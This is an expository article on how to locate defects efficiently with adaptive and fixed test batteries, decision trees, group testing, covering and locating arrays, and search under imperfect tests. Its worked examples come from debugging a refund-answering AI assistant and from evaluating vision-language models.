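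Dagan and colleagues prove that these two kinds of test, "is it before this point?" and "is it this one?", are enough to keep the average within one test of the entropy for every prior. There are only about 2*n* such tests for *n* candidates, whereas matching Huffman's average exactly for every prior would require a set of tests that grows roughly as 1.25ⁿ. Their procedure is also easy to follow by hand. It tests the likeliest remaining candidate alone if that candidate's probability is above 0.3. Otherwise, it splits the line where the probabilities on the two sides are most nearly equal. For the refund assistant, with the components ordered from A to H, the procedure tests A, then B, then splits C and D from the rest, and again averages 2.60 tests.

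Testing a single candidate helps most when one is much more likely than the others to be the cause. Suppose three successive changes have probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 of having caused the defect. A team that can only test whether the defect arose before a given point needs two tests to isolate the middle change, and 1.99 on average. Undoing the middle change first reduces the average to 1.02.

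### When only some tests exist

The engineers rarely have every test they would like, and the tests they have differ in cost. The *optimal decision tree* problem is to find the adaptive procedure with the least cost, given an outcome table, a prior and the cost of each test. Suppose several older versions are missing or will not run together, so the engineers have only the seven swaps below. Any swap that includes A takes three hours because restoring the old index is slow.

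| Swap | Hours | Chance that the failure vanishes | Bits | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| B | 1 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| C | 1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| G and H | 1 | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| E | 1 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| G | 1 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

A common approach is to choose tests *greedily*, picking whichever looks best now without planning further ahead. The information-based version works as follows.

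1. For each test, add up the probabilities of the remaining candidates that would make the failure vanish. Call the sum *q*.
2. Compute the expected information, *q* log₂(1/*q*) + (1 − *q*) log₂(1/(1 − *q*)). This is the average drop in entropy. It reaches its maximum of one bit when *q* is one half, and it is zero when the result is certain.
3. Divide by the test's cost and run the test with the highest figure.
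4. Update the probabilities in the light of the result and start again.

The most informative test in the table is the swap of A and B, which splits the prior 60/40, but it takes three hours and so yields only 0.32 bits an hour. Swapping B alone splits the prior 80/20 and takes one hour, so it yields 0.72 bits an hour. The greedy engineers therefore swap B first. If the failure persists, they swap C and D, then G and H, then E, and they use the three-hour swap only when A and F are the last two candidates. Their search takes 4.55 hours on average, slightly less than the 4.60 hours of a search that begins by swapping A and B.

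The best procedure takes 4.20 hours. It also tests B and then C and D, but then goes straight to swapping A and B. By then A has a two-in-three chance of being defective, so the engineers will probably need the slow test anyway, and running the quick tests first would mostly clear components that nobody suspected. The greedy rule doesn't account for this because it compares tests only by what the next result will yield.

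Greedy choice can also fail to minimize the average number of tests when all tests cost the same. If the engineers could again swap any group, under the greedy rule they would begin with an even split, such as A and C against the rest. The resulting tree averages 2.75 tests, while Huffman's tree, whose first split is less even, averages 2.60.

With eight candidates, a computer can find the best next test for every possible set of remaining candidates, so a greedy rule is unnecessary. The best test has the lowest sum of its own cost and the average cost of finishing from the sets it leaves. The computer solves the smallest sets first and uses those results to solve the larger ones. Eight candidates form only 255 sets, but 50 form about 10¹⁵, so greedy rules are usually the practical choice for problems of that size.

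### What the guarantees are worth

*A Simple Approximation Algorithm for Optimal Decision Tree* (Zhuo and Nagarajan, 2025) analyses a simpler greedy rule, which picks the test that eliminates the most candidates on average per unit of cost, measured here in hours. In the example, swapping C and D eliminates six candidates with probability 0.20 and two with probability 0.80, an average of 2.8 an hour. Swapping B eliminates 2.2 an hour, and swapping A and B eliminates 1.47, so the engineers begin with C and D. Following this rule throughout takes 4.65 hours on average, slightly longer than choosing by information.

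In exchange, this rule has a proven bound. For any costs, any prior and any number of possible results per test, its expected cost is at most 8(1 + ln *m*) times that of the best procedure, where *m* is the number of candidates and ln is the natural logarithm. Zhuo and Nagarajan prove this by comparing the chance that the greedy search is still running after spending a given amount with the chance that the best search is still running after spending a fixed fraction of that amount.

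They count candidates rather than probability because several earlier guarantees depend on the smallest probability in the prior. Adding one candidate with a one-in-a-billion chance weakens those guarantees, even if there are only eight candidates. *Approximation Algorithms for Optimal Decision Trees and Adaptive TSP Problems* had already removed this dependence for unequal costs and priors, but with a more complicated method. Zhuo and Nagarajan estimate that the constant multiplying the logarithm was over 100 in that method and in the two that followed it.

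No fast method can do much better in general, because it is NP-hard to guarantee an expected cost below ln *m* times the lowest possible. When all costs are equal, all probabilities are equal and each test has two results, choosing the test with the most even split guarantees a factor that grows slightly more slowly than ln *m*.

These guarantees are of little use for a small audit. With eight candidates, 8(1 + ln 8) is about 24.6, so the bound allows an average of 103 hours, while running all seven swaps takes nine hours. The guarantees are more useful for large problems, where they rule out a greedy search taking hundreds of times longer than it should because of an unlucky pattern in the outcome table. An audit team with a few dozen candidates would learn more by simulating its procedure on each candidate in turn and checking how many hours it takes.

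A greedy rule is most likely to go wrong when no single test achieves much but several together would. *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree* (Szyfelbein, 2026) addresses this by choosing tests in bundles. Each bundle must split the candidates into groups no larger than about 83% of the set being divided. The tester runs the bundle's tests in order, stops once few enough candidates remain, and then chooses a new bundle for those. No bundle costs more than the best tree does in its worst case, and narrowing *n* candidates down to one takes at most 3.65 log₂ *n* rounds, so the worst-case cost is at most 3.65 log₂ *n* times the lowest possible. If all candidates are equally likely, the same tree's average cost is at most 7.3 log₂ *n* times the lowest possible average.

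### Keeping the average and the worst case low together

In the refund example the two aims hardly conflict, since the tree with the lowest average needs at most one more test than halving. With a very uneven prior they can conflict badly. Suppose there are 1,024 candidates and each is half as likely as the one before, starting from one half. Testing them one at a time in that order takes two tests on average, the lowest possible, but can take as many as 1,023. Halving always takes 10 tests.

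*Trading off Worst and Expected Cost in Decision Tree Problems* (Saettler, Laber and Cicalese, 2014) combines the two trees to keep both the average and the worst case low. The search follows the tree with the low average until it is about to use up a set allowance, then switches to the tree with the low worst case for the remaining candidates. If the allowance is 10 tests, the engineers test the nine most likely candidates one at a time and then repeatedly halve the other 1,015. The search now takes at most 19 tests instead of 1,023, and its average rises only from 2.00 to 2.02 because only one search in 512 reaches the halving stage.

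The first tree has expected cost *E*, the second has worst-case cost *W*, and the allowance is *ρW*, where *ρ* is any positive number. The combined tree costs at most (1 + *ρ*)*W*, since the tester spends less than *ρW* before switching and at most *W* afterwards. Its expected cost is at most (1 + 1/*ρ*)*E*, because whenever the tester switches, the first tree would have cost at least *ρW* anyway, so an extra *W* adds at most a fraction 1/*ρ*. Saettler and Laber's *Approximation Algorithms for Decision Trees* describes a finer version of the procedure that lowers the second factor to 1/(1 − *e*^(−*ρ*)). A tester who accepts twice the best worst-case cost (*ρ* = 1) can thus keep the expected cost within 1.58 times the best. The paper also shows that no better trade-off is possible in general.

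This still leaves the problem of finding two good trees to combine. Cicalese, Laber and Saettler (2018), in *Decision Trees for Function Evaluation Simultaneous Optimization of Worst and Expected Cost*, instead build a single tree whose expected and worst-case costs are each within a factor of order log *n* of the lowest possible. They start with a sequence of tests that forms the tree's backbone. At each test, the backbone follows the result that leaves the most work to do, and the candidates with other results split off into smaller groups, where the same construction is repeated. They look for a backbone that has a low total cost, which limits the worst case, and that separates the likely candidates early, which keeps the average down. No fast method can achieve better factors unless P = NP.

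This appeals to an auditor because it protects against a bad prior. The worst-case bound does not depend on the probabilities, so it holds even if they are badly wrong, and the average is reasonable if they are right. Cicalese and colleagues give this protection as one motive for their work. Another is medical emergencies such as poisoning, where a long search can kill the patient.

In such an emergency, the doctor needs to know which antidote to give, and several poisons may have the same antidote. Cicalese and colleagues therefore let the search stop when all remaining candidates require the same treatment. Likewise, if the engineers would roll back the index and the retriever together anyway, they don't need to find out which one is defective, and the Huffman tree's average falls from 2.6 tests to 2.0.

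### When a positive result costs more

So far, the resources a test uses have not depended on its result. *Group-Testing on Hypergraphs with Variable-Cost Tests* (Clarfeld and Eppstein, 2019) describes a case where the time a test took depended heavily on the result. The tests searched for small sets of power lines whose joint failure would cause a large blackout, in a synthetic model of the western United States grid with 12,706 lines and transformers. Each test simulated the failure of a chosen set. The simulation ended quickly if little happened, but if a blackout began, the computer had to follow it from line to line. For sets of 96, a test that ended in a blackout took about 27.5 times as long as one that did not.

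They compared two ways of narrowing a set of 96 down to at most four. SIGHT is a form of halving designed to use few tests. Random Chemistry draws random subsets of a given smaller size until one also causes a blackout, then repeats this at the next size down. Both started from the same 500,000 random sets.

| Median for each set found | SIGHT | Random Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| All tests | 56 | 68 |
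| Tests that ended in a blackout | 10 | 8 |
| Seconds | 148.5 | 133.8 |

SIGHT needed 18% fewer tests, but Random Chemistry needed 10% less time. Random Chemistry tests many subsets that cause no blackout, but those tests are quick, and it needs only one slow blackout test at each subset size. Which method is faster depends on how much longer blackout tests take than the others. Clarfeld and Eppstein estimate that SIGHT would have been faster in this search if blackout tests had taken less than about 6.5 times as long on average. When they searched only for pairs of lines, the threshold was about 33. Clarfeld and Eppstein (2020), in *Group Testing for Efficiently Sampling Hypergraphs When Tests Have Variable Costs*, found the same pattern in artificial problems where they set the ratio themselves.

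The refund engineers may face a milder form of this. Suppose a rerun takes one hour if the failure persists, but if the failure vanishes they repeat the run several times to make sure, which takes five hours in all. Swapping A and B then takes 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 hours on average. Swapping the other six components, which splits the components into the same two groups, takes 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 hours. This difference would be hidden if the engineers only counted tests or assigned each test a single duration.

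Greedy selection can take such costs into account. To keep the worst-case cost low, Saettler and colleagues count the pairs of candidates that the tester still has to tell apart. For each possible result of a test, they divide the cost of that result by the number of pairs it would remove. They score each test by its highest ratio and choose the test with the lowest score. For tests with two possible results, the worst-case cost is again within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

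### Information that does not change the decision

Choosing tests by how much information they give also assumes that the tester needs to know the answer. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (Hwang and Won, 2026) tests this assumption on 24 simulated devices. Each device has two stages, and each stage accepts or rejects a setting according to a hidden rule. A controller knows that its model of the rule is wrong and has a list of possible repairs that fit the observations so far. For each task, it can try one of several routes through the device, test a setting at a cost, or use a backup that always works and costs 8 units. The measure of performance is the total cost of completing the tasks.

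In the first comparison, the controller treated each of 1,536 tasks separately, and every test incurred the full cost of resetting and preparing the device. The total cost was 13,672.5 units when the controller chose tests by information per unit of cost, and 9,029.75 when it ran no tests. In both cases, the controller gave extra weight to a repair proposed by the language model GPT-6 Astra. With equal weight on every possible repair, the totals were 13,836.5 and 9,263.75. Using the backup every time would have cost 12,288 units, less than either total with testing.

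The comparison is harsh because this controller kept running up to two tests per task without checking whether they were worth running, and it carried nothing it learned over to the next task. The result is therefore weak evidence against ranking tests by how informative they are, but it shows how much a team can lose by testing whenever it is uncertain.

The second comparison was fairer. Each device did 64 jobs in a row, the controller learned from ordinary work as well as from tests, and each method of choosing tests could use at most four per device. This time the information rule picked the most informative test without dividing by cost, while the competing rule picked the test with the largest expected saving on the remaining jobs.

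| Choice of tests | Total cost, extra weight on the AI's repair | Total cost, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8,500.25 | 7,959.50 |
| Random (average of 32 draws) | 8,346.97 | 8,060.05 |
| Most informative | 8,216.25 | 7,920.50 |
| Largest expected saving | 8,069.25 | 7,977.75 |

Neither method of choosing tests always had the lower cost. When the controller favoured the AI's repair, which was fully correct for only 16 of the 48 hidden rules, choosing by expected saving cost less than choosing the most informative tests, but the difference came from only two devices. With equal weights, choosing the most informative tests had the lowest cost, but its advantage over no testing was under half a percent and could easily be chance. The weights made a larger difference than the choice of tests. A controller that gave all repairs equal weight and ran no tests did better than any controller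 that favoured the AI's repair.

Hwang and Won also explain when a tester should leave the defect unidentified. If the same action is best whatever a test shows, the test cannot reduce the cost of acting and is not worth running. In one task they recorded, the controller had nine possible rules for the second stage and was about to use the backup. It ran one test, which cost 1 unit and eliminated four rules, and then completed the task by a route that cost 3.25 units. It had no reason to choose between the remaining five rules, since it had already saved 3.75 units compared with the backup. Even the one test was avoidable, because with equal weights the controller took a route costing 3.25 units without testing anything.

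## Writing the whole battery in advance

Engineers who choose each test based on the last result have to wait for that result. If every swap takes an hour, engineers using the Huffman tree locate the defect in the refund assistant in 2.60 hours on average. With several copies of the assistant, they could instead run a fixed battery, starting all the swaps together and reading the results an hour later. They would usually run more tests but finish sooner.

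A fixed battery also suits a team whose results arrive in batches, for instance because a panel of lawyers grades the answers once a week. Sometimes a customer or regulator requires the list of tests before the audit starts, so that nobody can add or drop tests to suit the results.

Teams that compare two versions of a system also need a fixed battery, because both versions have to be run on the same tests. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) gave four models that answer questions about pictures the same altered pictures (blurred or darkened, for example) and the same mistyped questions. When both the picture and the question were altered, Qwen2.5-VL was right slightly more often than LLaVA-1.5, 67.3% of the time against 66.6%. But in the cases where all four models had handled each alteration on its own, Qwen2.5-VL did worse than LLaVA-1.5 by 0.4 percentage points. This second comparison was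 possible only because every model had received the same inputs.

### A battery from binary numbers

A fixed battery can locate a single defect only if no two candidates have identical columns in its outcome table. For eight components, three tests are enough. Each component gets a three-digit binary number, from 000 for A and 001 for B up to 111 for H. The first test swaps every component whose first digit is 1, and the second and third tests do the same for the second and third digits. As before, an outcome of 1 means the failure vanishes.

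| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap E, F, G, H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap C, D, G, H | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Swap B, D, F, H | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the failure vanishes in the first and third tests but persists in the second, the pattern is 101 and the defect is in F. Adaptive halving also takes three tests in the worst case, so with one defect, fixing the tests in advance doesn't raise that maximum. It does raise the average slightly, because the engineers can't stop early when the defect is in a likely place such as A.

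The engineers need a fourth test if the list of components may be incomplete. When the defect is outside the list, no swap removes the failure, so the pattern is 000, the same as for A. "None of these" is a ninth case, and three tests with two possible results each have only eight patterns. The fourth test can swap A alone, which separates A from "none of these" as well as swapping all eight components would, takes less work and gives some protection against a second defect.

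Suppose D and E are both defective and either alone produces the wrong terms. None of the first three tests swaps both, so the failure persists each time and the results again match a defect in A. Swapping all eight components would remove the failure and seem to confirm that A is defective. If the engineers instead swap only A, the failure persists and they conclude "none of these". That is also wrong, but they keep looking and don't replace a sound component.

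### Locating several defects

To locate two defects when either alone produces the wrong terms, the engineers should treat the components they leave in place like the samples in a pooled blood test. The failure disappears only if all of those components are sound.

Colbourn and Syrotiuk (2018), in *On a Combinatorial Framework for Fault Characterization*, call a design *separable* for *d* defects if every set of up to *d* defects produces a different pattern of results. Eight components can have up to two defects in 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 ways, and five pass/fail tests can produce only 32 patterns, so a separable design for two defects needs at least six tests. The results are then enough to identify the defects, but engineers may have to compare them with every possible set of defects to do so.

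A *disjunct* design makes this last step easy. Whichever *d* components are defective, every sound component is in at least one pool that contains none of them. That pool comes out clean, so the engineers strike out every component that appears in a clean pool, and only the defective ones remain.

With eight components, a disjunct design for two defects needs eight tests, which is no better than testing each component separately. The design starts to save tests when there are more components. If the assistant has grown to twelve components, A to L, nine tests can be arranged in a three-by-three square, with each component assigned to the three tests on a different line. There are twelve lines, counting diagonals that wrap around the edges, and no two lines share more than one test.

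| Test | Components left in place | If A and F are defective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, D, G, J | Failure persists |
| 2 | A, E, H, K | Failure persists |
| 3 | A, F, I, L | Failure persists |
| 4 | B, D, I, K | Failure vanishes |
| 5 | B, E, G, L | Failure vanishes |
| 6 | B, F, H, J | Failure persists |
| 7 | C, D, H, L | Failure vanishes |
| 8 | C, E, I, J | Failure vanishes |
| 9 | C, F, G, K | Failure persists |

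Tests 4, 5, 7 and 8 clear every component except A and F. The method works for any two defects because each sound component is in three pools and shares at most one of them with each defect, so at least one of its pools contains no defect. If there are three or more defects, some sound components may remain suspects too. But the engineers will know there are more than two defects, because two defects never leave more than two suspects.

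### What it costs to fix the tests

The same idea works for 1,000 components with up to five defects. The components are numbered from 0 to 999, and dividing a component's number by 37 gives a quotient *a* and a remainder *b*. The battery has 222 tests, in six groups of 37, with the tests in each group numbered from 0 to 36. In group *j* (from 0 to 5), the component goes in the test whose number is the remainder of *b* + *ja* after division by 37. Each component is therefore in six tests, and because 37 is prime, no two components share more than one. Five defects can therefore spoil at most five of a sound component's six tests.

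An adaptive tester would need far fewer tests. She could test all the components together to see whether any defect remains, find one by repeatedly halving the group, set that component aside and start again. This takes at most 11 tests per defect, or 55 in all.

In general, finding *d* defects among *n* candidates takes roughly *d* log(*n*/*d*) tests if the tester can adapt. A fixed battery that must work for every possible set of *d* defects needs at least about *d*² log *n* / log *d*, unless testing every candidate separately takes fewer. In a design like the one above, each component has to be in more than *d* pools, so that a sound component is in at least one pool without a defect. A pool can hold only about one in *d* of the components, because a fuller one would nearly always contain a defect and so clear none of them. Putting *n* components into about *d* pools each, with *n*/*d*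 places in a pool, takes about *d*² pools. Fixing the tests in advance therefore adds few tests when there are one or two defects, but many when there are more.

### Defects that need two settings at once

Some defects appear only when settings combine. The refund assistant may give the right terms when only Spanish or only the order-lookup tool is on, but the wrong terms when both are on. The candidates here are pairs of values, such as "Spanish on, tool on". Ten on/off settings form 45 pairs, and each pair can take four combinations of values, which makes 180 candidates. Trying every configuration would take 1,024 tests, but each test sets all ten settings and so covers 45 of the 180 candidates.

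A *covering array* is a battery in which every pair of values occurs in at least one test. For ten settings, six tests are enough:

| Test | Settings that are on (the rest are off) |
|---|---|
| First | None |
| Second | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| Third | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |
| Fourth | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 10 |
| Fifth | 2, 4, 6, 7, 9, 10 |
| Sixth | 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 |

Every setting is off in the first test, which covers all the pairs with both settings off. Each setting is on in three of the other five tests, and no two settings are on in the same three. Any two groups of three tests out of five overlap, so any two settings are on together at least once. Since the groups differ, each setting is also on at least once while the other is off. For settings with more than two values, engineers can use programs such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for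 Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026).

A covering array detects a faulty pair but usually doesn't locate it. Suppose setting 1 is Spanish, setting 2 is the tool, and the assistant fails when both are on. The second and third tests then fail. The same two tests would fail if the fault came from settings 1 and 3 both being on, from 2 and 3 both being on, or from any one of settings 1, 2 and 3 being on while setting 10 is off. So six pairs could explain the failures, and a fault in some other pairs would leave 15 possibilities.

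Six pass/fail tests can produce only 64 patterns of results, too few to distinguish the 181 cases that a battery must tell apart to locate the faulty pair, counting the case with no fault. At least eight tests are needed to produce enough patterns, but the true minimum is eleven. In *Finding minimum locating arrays using a CSP solver*, Konishi, Nakagawa and colleagues (2019) used a computer to search for *locating arrays*, in which each faulty pair produces its own pattern of failures, and found one with eleven tests for ten settings.

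Ten tests are too few because each contains only 45 pairs, which allows 450 appearances in total. For all the patterns to differ, at most 10 pairs can appear in exactly one test, 45 in exactly two and 120 in exactly three. The remaining five pairs must each appear in at least four. This requires at least 10 + 90 + 360 + 20 = 480 appearances, more than ten tests allow.

In the array that Konishi and colleagues found, the fault triggered by combining Spanish with the tool makes only tests 10 and 11 fail. Those two tests agree on five settings and so share ten pairs of values, but the other nine pairs all occur in tests that pass. For four settings, locating a fault takes seven tests, while covering every pair takes five. For 20 settings, the smallest locating array they found has 17 tests, though a smaller one may exist.

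If the engineers can wait for a second round of tests, they don't need all eleven. After the six covering tests they have six suspect pairs, and a test with settings 1, 2, 3 and 10 on contains three of them. They can keep dividing the suspects in this way and find the faulty pair after at most nine tests in total.

A *detecting array* meets a stricter condition, similar to that of a disjunct design, that lets the engineers find the faulty pairs by listing those that occur only in failed tests. However, Colbourn and Syrotiuk report that no such array can handle two faulty pairs when the settings are on/off. Suppose the assistant fails in Spanish with the tool on and also with the tool off. Every Spanish test then fails, so no test can rule out a pair that includes Spanish. In this case the engineers should suspect the Spanish setting itself.

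Colbourn and Syrotiuk also warn that some tests in an array may be impossible to run, and that one combination of settings can hide the failure another would cause. Engineers can design an array around combinations they know to be impossible, but they can do little about hidden failures unless they know how one combination masks another.

### Ranking the remaining suspects

When a covering array leaves many suspects, engineers need to decide which to investigate first. *BayesFLo* (Ji, Mak and colleagues, 2026) ranks them by probability.

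1. The engineers give each value of each setting a prior probability of being faulty. They can raise it for settings they distrust, such as recently added ones.
2. The prior for a combination is the product of the priors for its values. A combination of three values therefore starts out less likely than any pair it contains.
3. Any combination that occurs in a passed test gets a probability of zero. One that occurs in no test keeps its prior.
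4. For each remaining suspect, the program takes the failed tests that contain it and computes the prior probability that faulty combinations among the suspects would explain them all. It divides the suspect's own prior by this figure.

If a single test fails and contains four equally likely suspects, for example, each gets a probability of about one in four.

Ji and colleagues tried BayesFLo on two systems. The first was a program from an aircraft collision-warning system, with a documented fault that appears only when three inputs take particular values. The second was a set of scenarios for testing whether a self-driving car brakes for pedestrians. They chose the fault in the second system themselves, specifying that the car fails when it is driving fast and the road reflects light. They compared BayesFLo with BEN, an older method that requires engineers to investigate all suspect pairs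 before any suspect triples.

| | Aircraft warning | Pedestrian braking |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 12 | 15 |
| Tests run | 19 | 23 |
| Tests failed | 2 | 6 |
| Place of the true cause, BEN | 9th | 5th |
| BayesFLo with equal priors | 1st (0.55) | Tied 1st (0.50) |
| BayesFLo with a hint | 1st (0.65) | 1st (0.67) |

In the aircraft case, BayesFLo ranked a triple above eight suspect pairs, although triples have lower priors. With equal priors, each value had a probability of 1/30, so each pair had 1/900 and each triple 1/27,000. But no suspect pair occurred in both failed tests, so two pairs would have to be faulty to explain both failures, which has a probability of 1/810,000 for any particular two pairs. The true triple occurred in both tests and could explain both failures alone, which made it 30 times as likely as any particular two pairs.

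The hints were generous, since in each case Ji and colleagues doubled the prior for a group of inputs that included part of the true cause. But the method did nearly as well without them. Having only two cases is a more serious limitation. It was also lucky that the aircraft battery caught the fault, because the battery was guaranteed to include every pair in some test but not every triple, and could have missed the fault completely.

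Some of the lower-ranked probabilities are also too high. In the pedestrian case with a hint, the true cause has a probability of 0.67. If it is faulty, it explains all six failures, and there is no further reason to suspect anything else. No other combination should therefore have a probability much above 0.33, yet the next one on the list has 0.44. The same happens in the aircraft case, where the figures are 0.65 and 0.42. The error arises in step 4, where the calculation uses only the failed tests that contain the suspect and leaves out how well a rival explains the others. This doesn't affect the true cause in either case, because the true cause occurs in every failed test. However, Ji and colleagues suggest investigating every combination with a probability above 0.05, which means 39 combinations in the pedestrian case, and a correct calculation would probably shorten that list considerably.

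The list can also guide further testing. Ji, Mak and colleagues (2024), in *MaLT*, propose running a covering array, ranking the suspect combinations with BayesFLo and then choosing further tests one at a time. The penalty is 1 for blaming a sound combination and *W* for overlooking a faulty one, where the engineers choose *W*. To minimise the expected penalty, they should treat a combination as faulty if its probability of being faulty is at least 1/(1 + *W*), which is 10% when *W* is 9. They should choose the next test that is expected to reduce the total penalty over all suspects the most. *MaLT* reports no experiments of its own. It refers to the BayesFLo results for the first two steps and describes the choice of further tests as still under development.

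### Covering arrays on language and vision models

Designed batteries suit prompts because a prompt's components can strengthen or cancel one another. *TCARD* (2026) uses one to find, in as few runs as possible, the small number of components that improve a language model's performance. In deep learning generally, *TestifAI* (2026) notes that testers have used covering arrays to generate varied inputs, but not to model how alterations interact.

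Wan and Wang provide evidence on whether covering arrays find many failures in learned systems. They altered each picture in five ways and each question in five ways, at four strengths each, which gives 400 combinations per question. Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly under each alteration alone, the models got 26% to 29% wrong under at least one combination. But they failed fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on those questions, so an average score would have hidden the problem.

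They then compared methods for choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. The table shows the share of vulnerable questions for which each method found at least one failure.

| Choice of 25 tests | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Covering arrays (average of 64) | 52.7% | 57.1% |
| Strongest alterations first | 65.2% | 67.7% |
| Order learned from other models | 80.0% | 80.2% |

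Testing the strongest alterations first found more failures than any of the 64 covering arrays. The arrays included every pair of values, such as "blurred picture" with "keyboard errors", but many failures also depended on how strong each alteration was. An array that covers pairs can easily miss a failure that depends on four values at once. Covering arrays are also designed to keep the whole battery short, and Colbourn and Syrotiuk point out that this is a different aim from finding the first failure quickly.

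Most of the failures were real. When Wan and Wang reran them, about 90% recurred, and they confirmed 57 of the 71 they reviewed by hand. But the four models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail on different combinations.

The learned order did best because the models tended to fail on the same combinations. It also took by far the most calls to produce from scratch, between 327,000 and 420,000 to the other models. Using it to test a new model on 300 questions took only 10,000 to 13,000 calls. A team that has already tested earlier versions in full can reuse those results and avoid most of the calls needed to learn the order.

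## When test results can be wrong

The methods described so far assume that every test result is correct, but results from AI systems are often wrong. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the saved conversation may produce "30 days" in one run and "14 days" in the next. The judge also makes mistakes, such as accepting wrong refund terms because the reply sounds confident. Some defects cause only occasional failures, as Anthropic's infrastructure bugs did, so a clean run is weak evidence that the defect is absent.

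Repeating a test removes some of these errors. If the model samples its words anew in each run, the majority result of several runs is more reliable than a single result. But a *persistent* error returns every time. A judge that misreads "within a fortnight" may misread it in ten copies of the same answer, and ten gradings are then no more reliable than one. Most of the failures in Wan and Wang's tests of vision models recurred on a rerun, but when they checked failures by hand, they didn't confirm all of them. Since a failure that recurs is not always real, a team needs a second judge or a person to check some of the grades.

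### Inspections that can miss

Suppose the engineers have narrowed the defect down to two components, each of which takes an hour to inspect. The defect is in the standing instructions with probability 0.6 and in the refund calculator with probability 0.4. An engineer who reads the long instructions notices a faulty sentence only half the time, while running the calculator on sample orders exposes a fault 90% of the time. An hour spent on the instructions finds the defect with probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and an hour spent on the calculator finds it with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The engineers should start with the calculator, even though the defect is more likely to be in the instructions.

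In general, let *p* be a candidate's prior probability, *q* the chance that one inspection detects a defect there, and *c* the cost of the inspection. The *n*th inspection of that candidate finds the defect with probability

*p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹*q*,

because the defect must be there and the first *n* − 1 inspections must have missed it. Black (1965), in *Discrete Sequential Search*, observed that every search with a finite expected cost contains the same inspections and differs only in their order. Each inspection can therefore count as a separate item with its own probability and cost. By the earlier argument about swapping neighbours, the engineers should run the inspections from the highest ratio of probability to cost down to the lowest. This order is always possible, since the ratio falls each time they inspect the same candidate again.

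| Inspection | Instructions | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.300 | 0.360 |
| Second | 0.150 | 0.036 |
| Third | 0.075 | 0.004 |
| Fourth | 0.038 | 0.0004 |

The engineers inspect the calculator once, then the instructions up to four times, then the calculator again. The search takes 2.46 hours on average, compared with 2.89 if they start with the calculator and alternate.

They can follow the rule without a table. After a clean inspection, they multiply that candidate's probability by 1 − *q* and rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. A clean inspection of the calculator lowers its probability from 0.40 to 0.06 and raises that of the instructions to 0.94. They then inspect the candidate with the highest current ratio of probability × chance of detection to cost. If the engineers may also give up, and finding the defect is worth the same wherever it is, *A Problem in Optimal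 Search and Stop* shows that they should either inspect the candidate with the highest ratio or stop.

The rule assumes that each inspection misses a defect independently of the others. An engineer who has skimmed past a faulty sentence once will probably do so again, so a colleague should do the second reading. *Sequential Search with Random Overlook Probabilities* (Hall, 1976) gives conditions under which a similar rule is still optimal when the chance of a miss varies at random.

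Engineers without a usable prior can again choose a random order of inspection and repeat it until they find the defect. Suppose there are eight components, each inspection takes an hour, and inspecting the defective component reveals the defect with probability *q*, whichever component it is. Lidbetter's formula then gives an average search time of 8/*q* − 3.5 hours wherever the defect is. That is 12.5 hours if inspections miss the defect half the time and 4.5 hours if they never miss it. When detection chances differ between components, Lidbetter considers it unrealistic to expect a general formula for the best random order.

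### False alarms, and tests at two levels

An inspection can also report a fault in a sound component. Suppose inspections miss 10% of real faults and give false alarms on 10% of sound components. With the original priors, an alarm on the document index (A) raises its probability of being defective to 86%. An alarm on the formatting program (H), which has a prior of only 0.05, raises its probability to 32%. Engineers who replaced H after one alarm would probably discard a sound component and leave the defect in place. A second, independent alarm would raise H's probability to 81%.

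In *Sequential diagnosis of k-out-of-n systems with imperfect tests*, Wei, Talla Nobibon and Leus prefer to start from the share of results that are correct, because a tester holding a result wants to know whether to repair the component. In their example, 90% of alarms and 90% of clean results from a phone's Wi-Fi test are correct, and 18.75% of all results are alarms. These figures imply that a quarter of the modules are faulty and that the test misses 32.5% of the faulty ones, even though 90% of its results are correct. The 90% also depends on how common faults are, so it can't be applied to a component that fails more or less often.

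The 1960 model in *Optimum Search Routines for Automatic Fault Location* searches modules first and then the elements inside them. Each test has its own cost, and at either level it may miss a real fault or report one that doesn't exist.

In the refund assistant, suppose that A and B form a retrieval module with a prior probability of 0.60 of containing the defect. Tests of the module and of its individual components miss a defect 10% of the time and give a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no defect. The module test gives an alarm, which raises the module's probability to 0.93, but separate inspections of A and B both come back clean. Either the alarm was false or an inspection missed the defect. The clean inspections exactly cancel the alarm, and the module's probability returns to 0.60.

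Firstman and Gluss expected the error rates to be hard to estimate. They thought their analysis might be most useful for showing how much each estimate affects the search.

### How errors compound in shared tests

When engineers locate a defect by halving, one wrong result makes them search the wrong half, and later tests in that half can't correct the mistake. If each result is wrong one time in ten, three halving steps all succeed 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. Running each test three times and taking the majority makes each step 97.2% reliable and the whole search 92% reliable, but it takes nine runs instead of three. The engineers can skip the third run when the first two agree, which reduces the average to 6.5 runs without changing the result.

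Longer searches fail more often. With 1,000 candidates and ten steps, a search that runs each test once finds the defect only 35% of the time, and one that takes the majority result of three runs finds it 75% of the time. *Bayesian bisection* (2024), a developer's account of hunting for a rare test failure, describes a ten-step search that would take about four days. If one step missed the failure by chance, all the versions that had seemed good would be in doubt again, and the developer would have to restart the search on a smaller range. He wanted a way to reuse the hours of results he already had.

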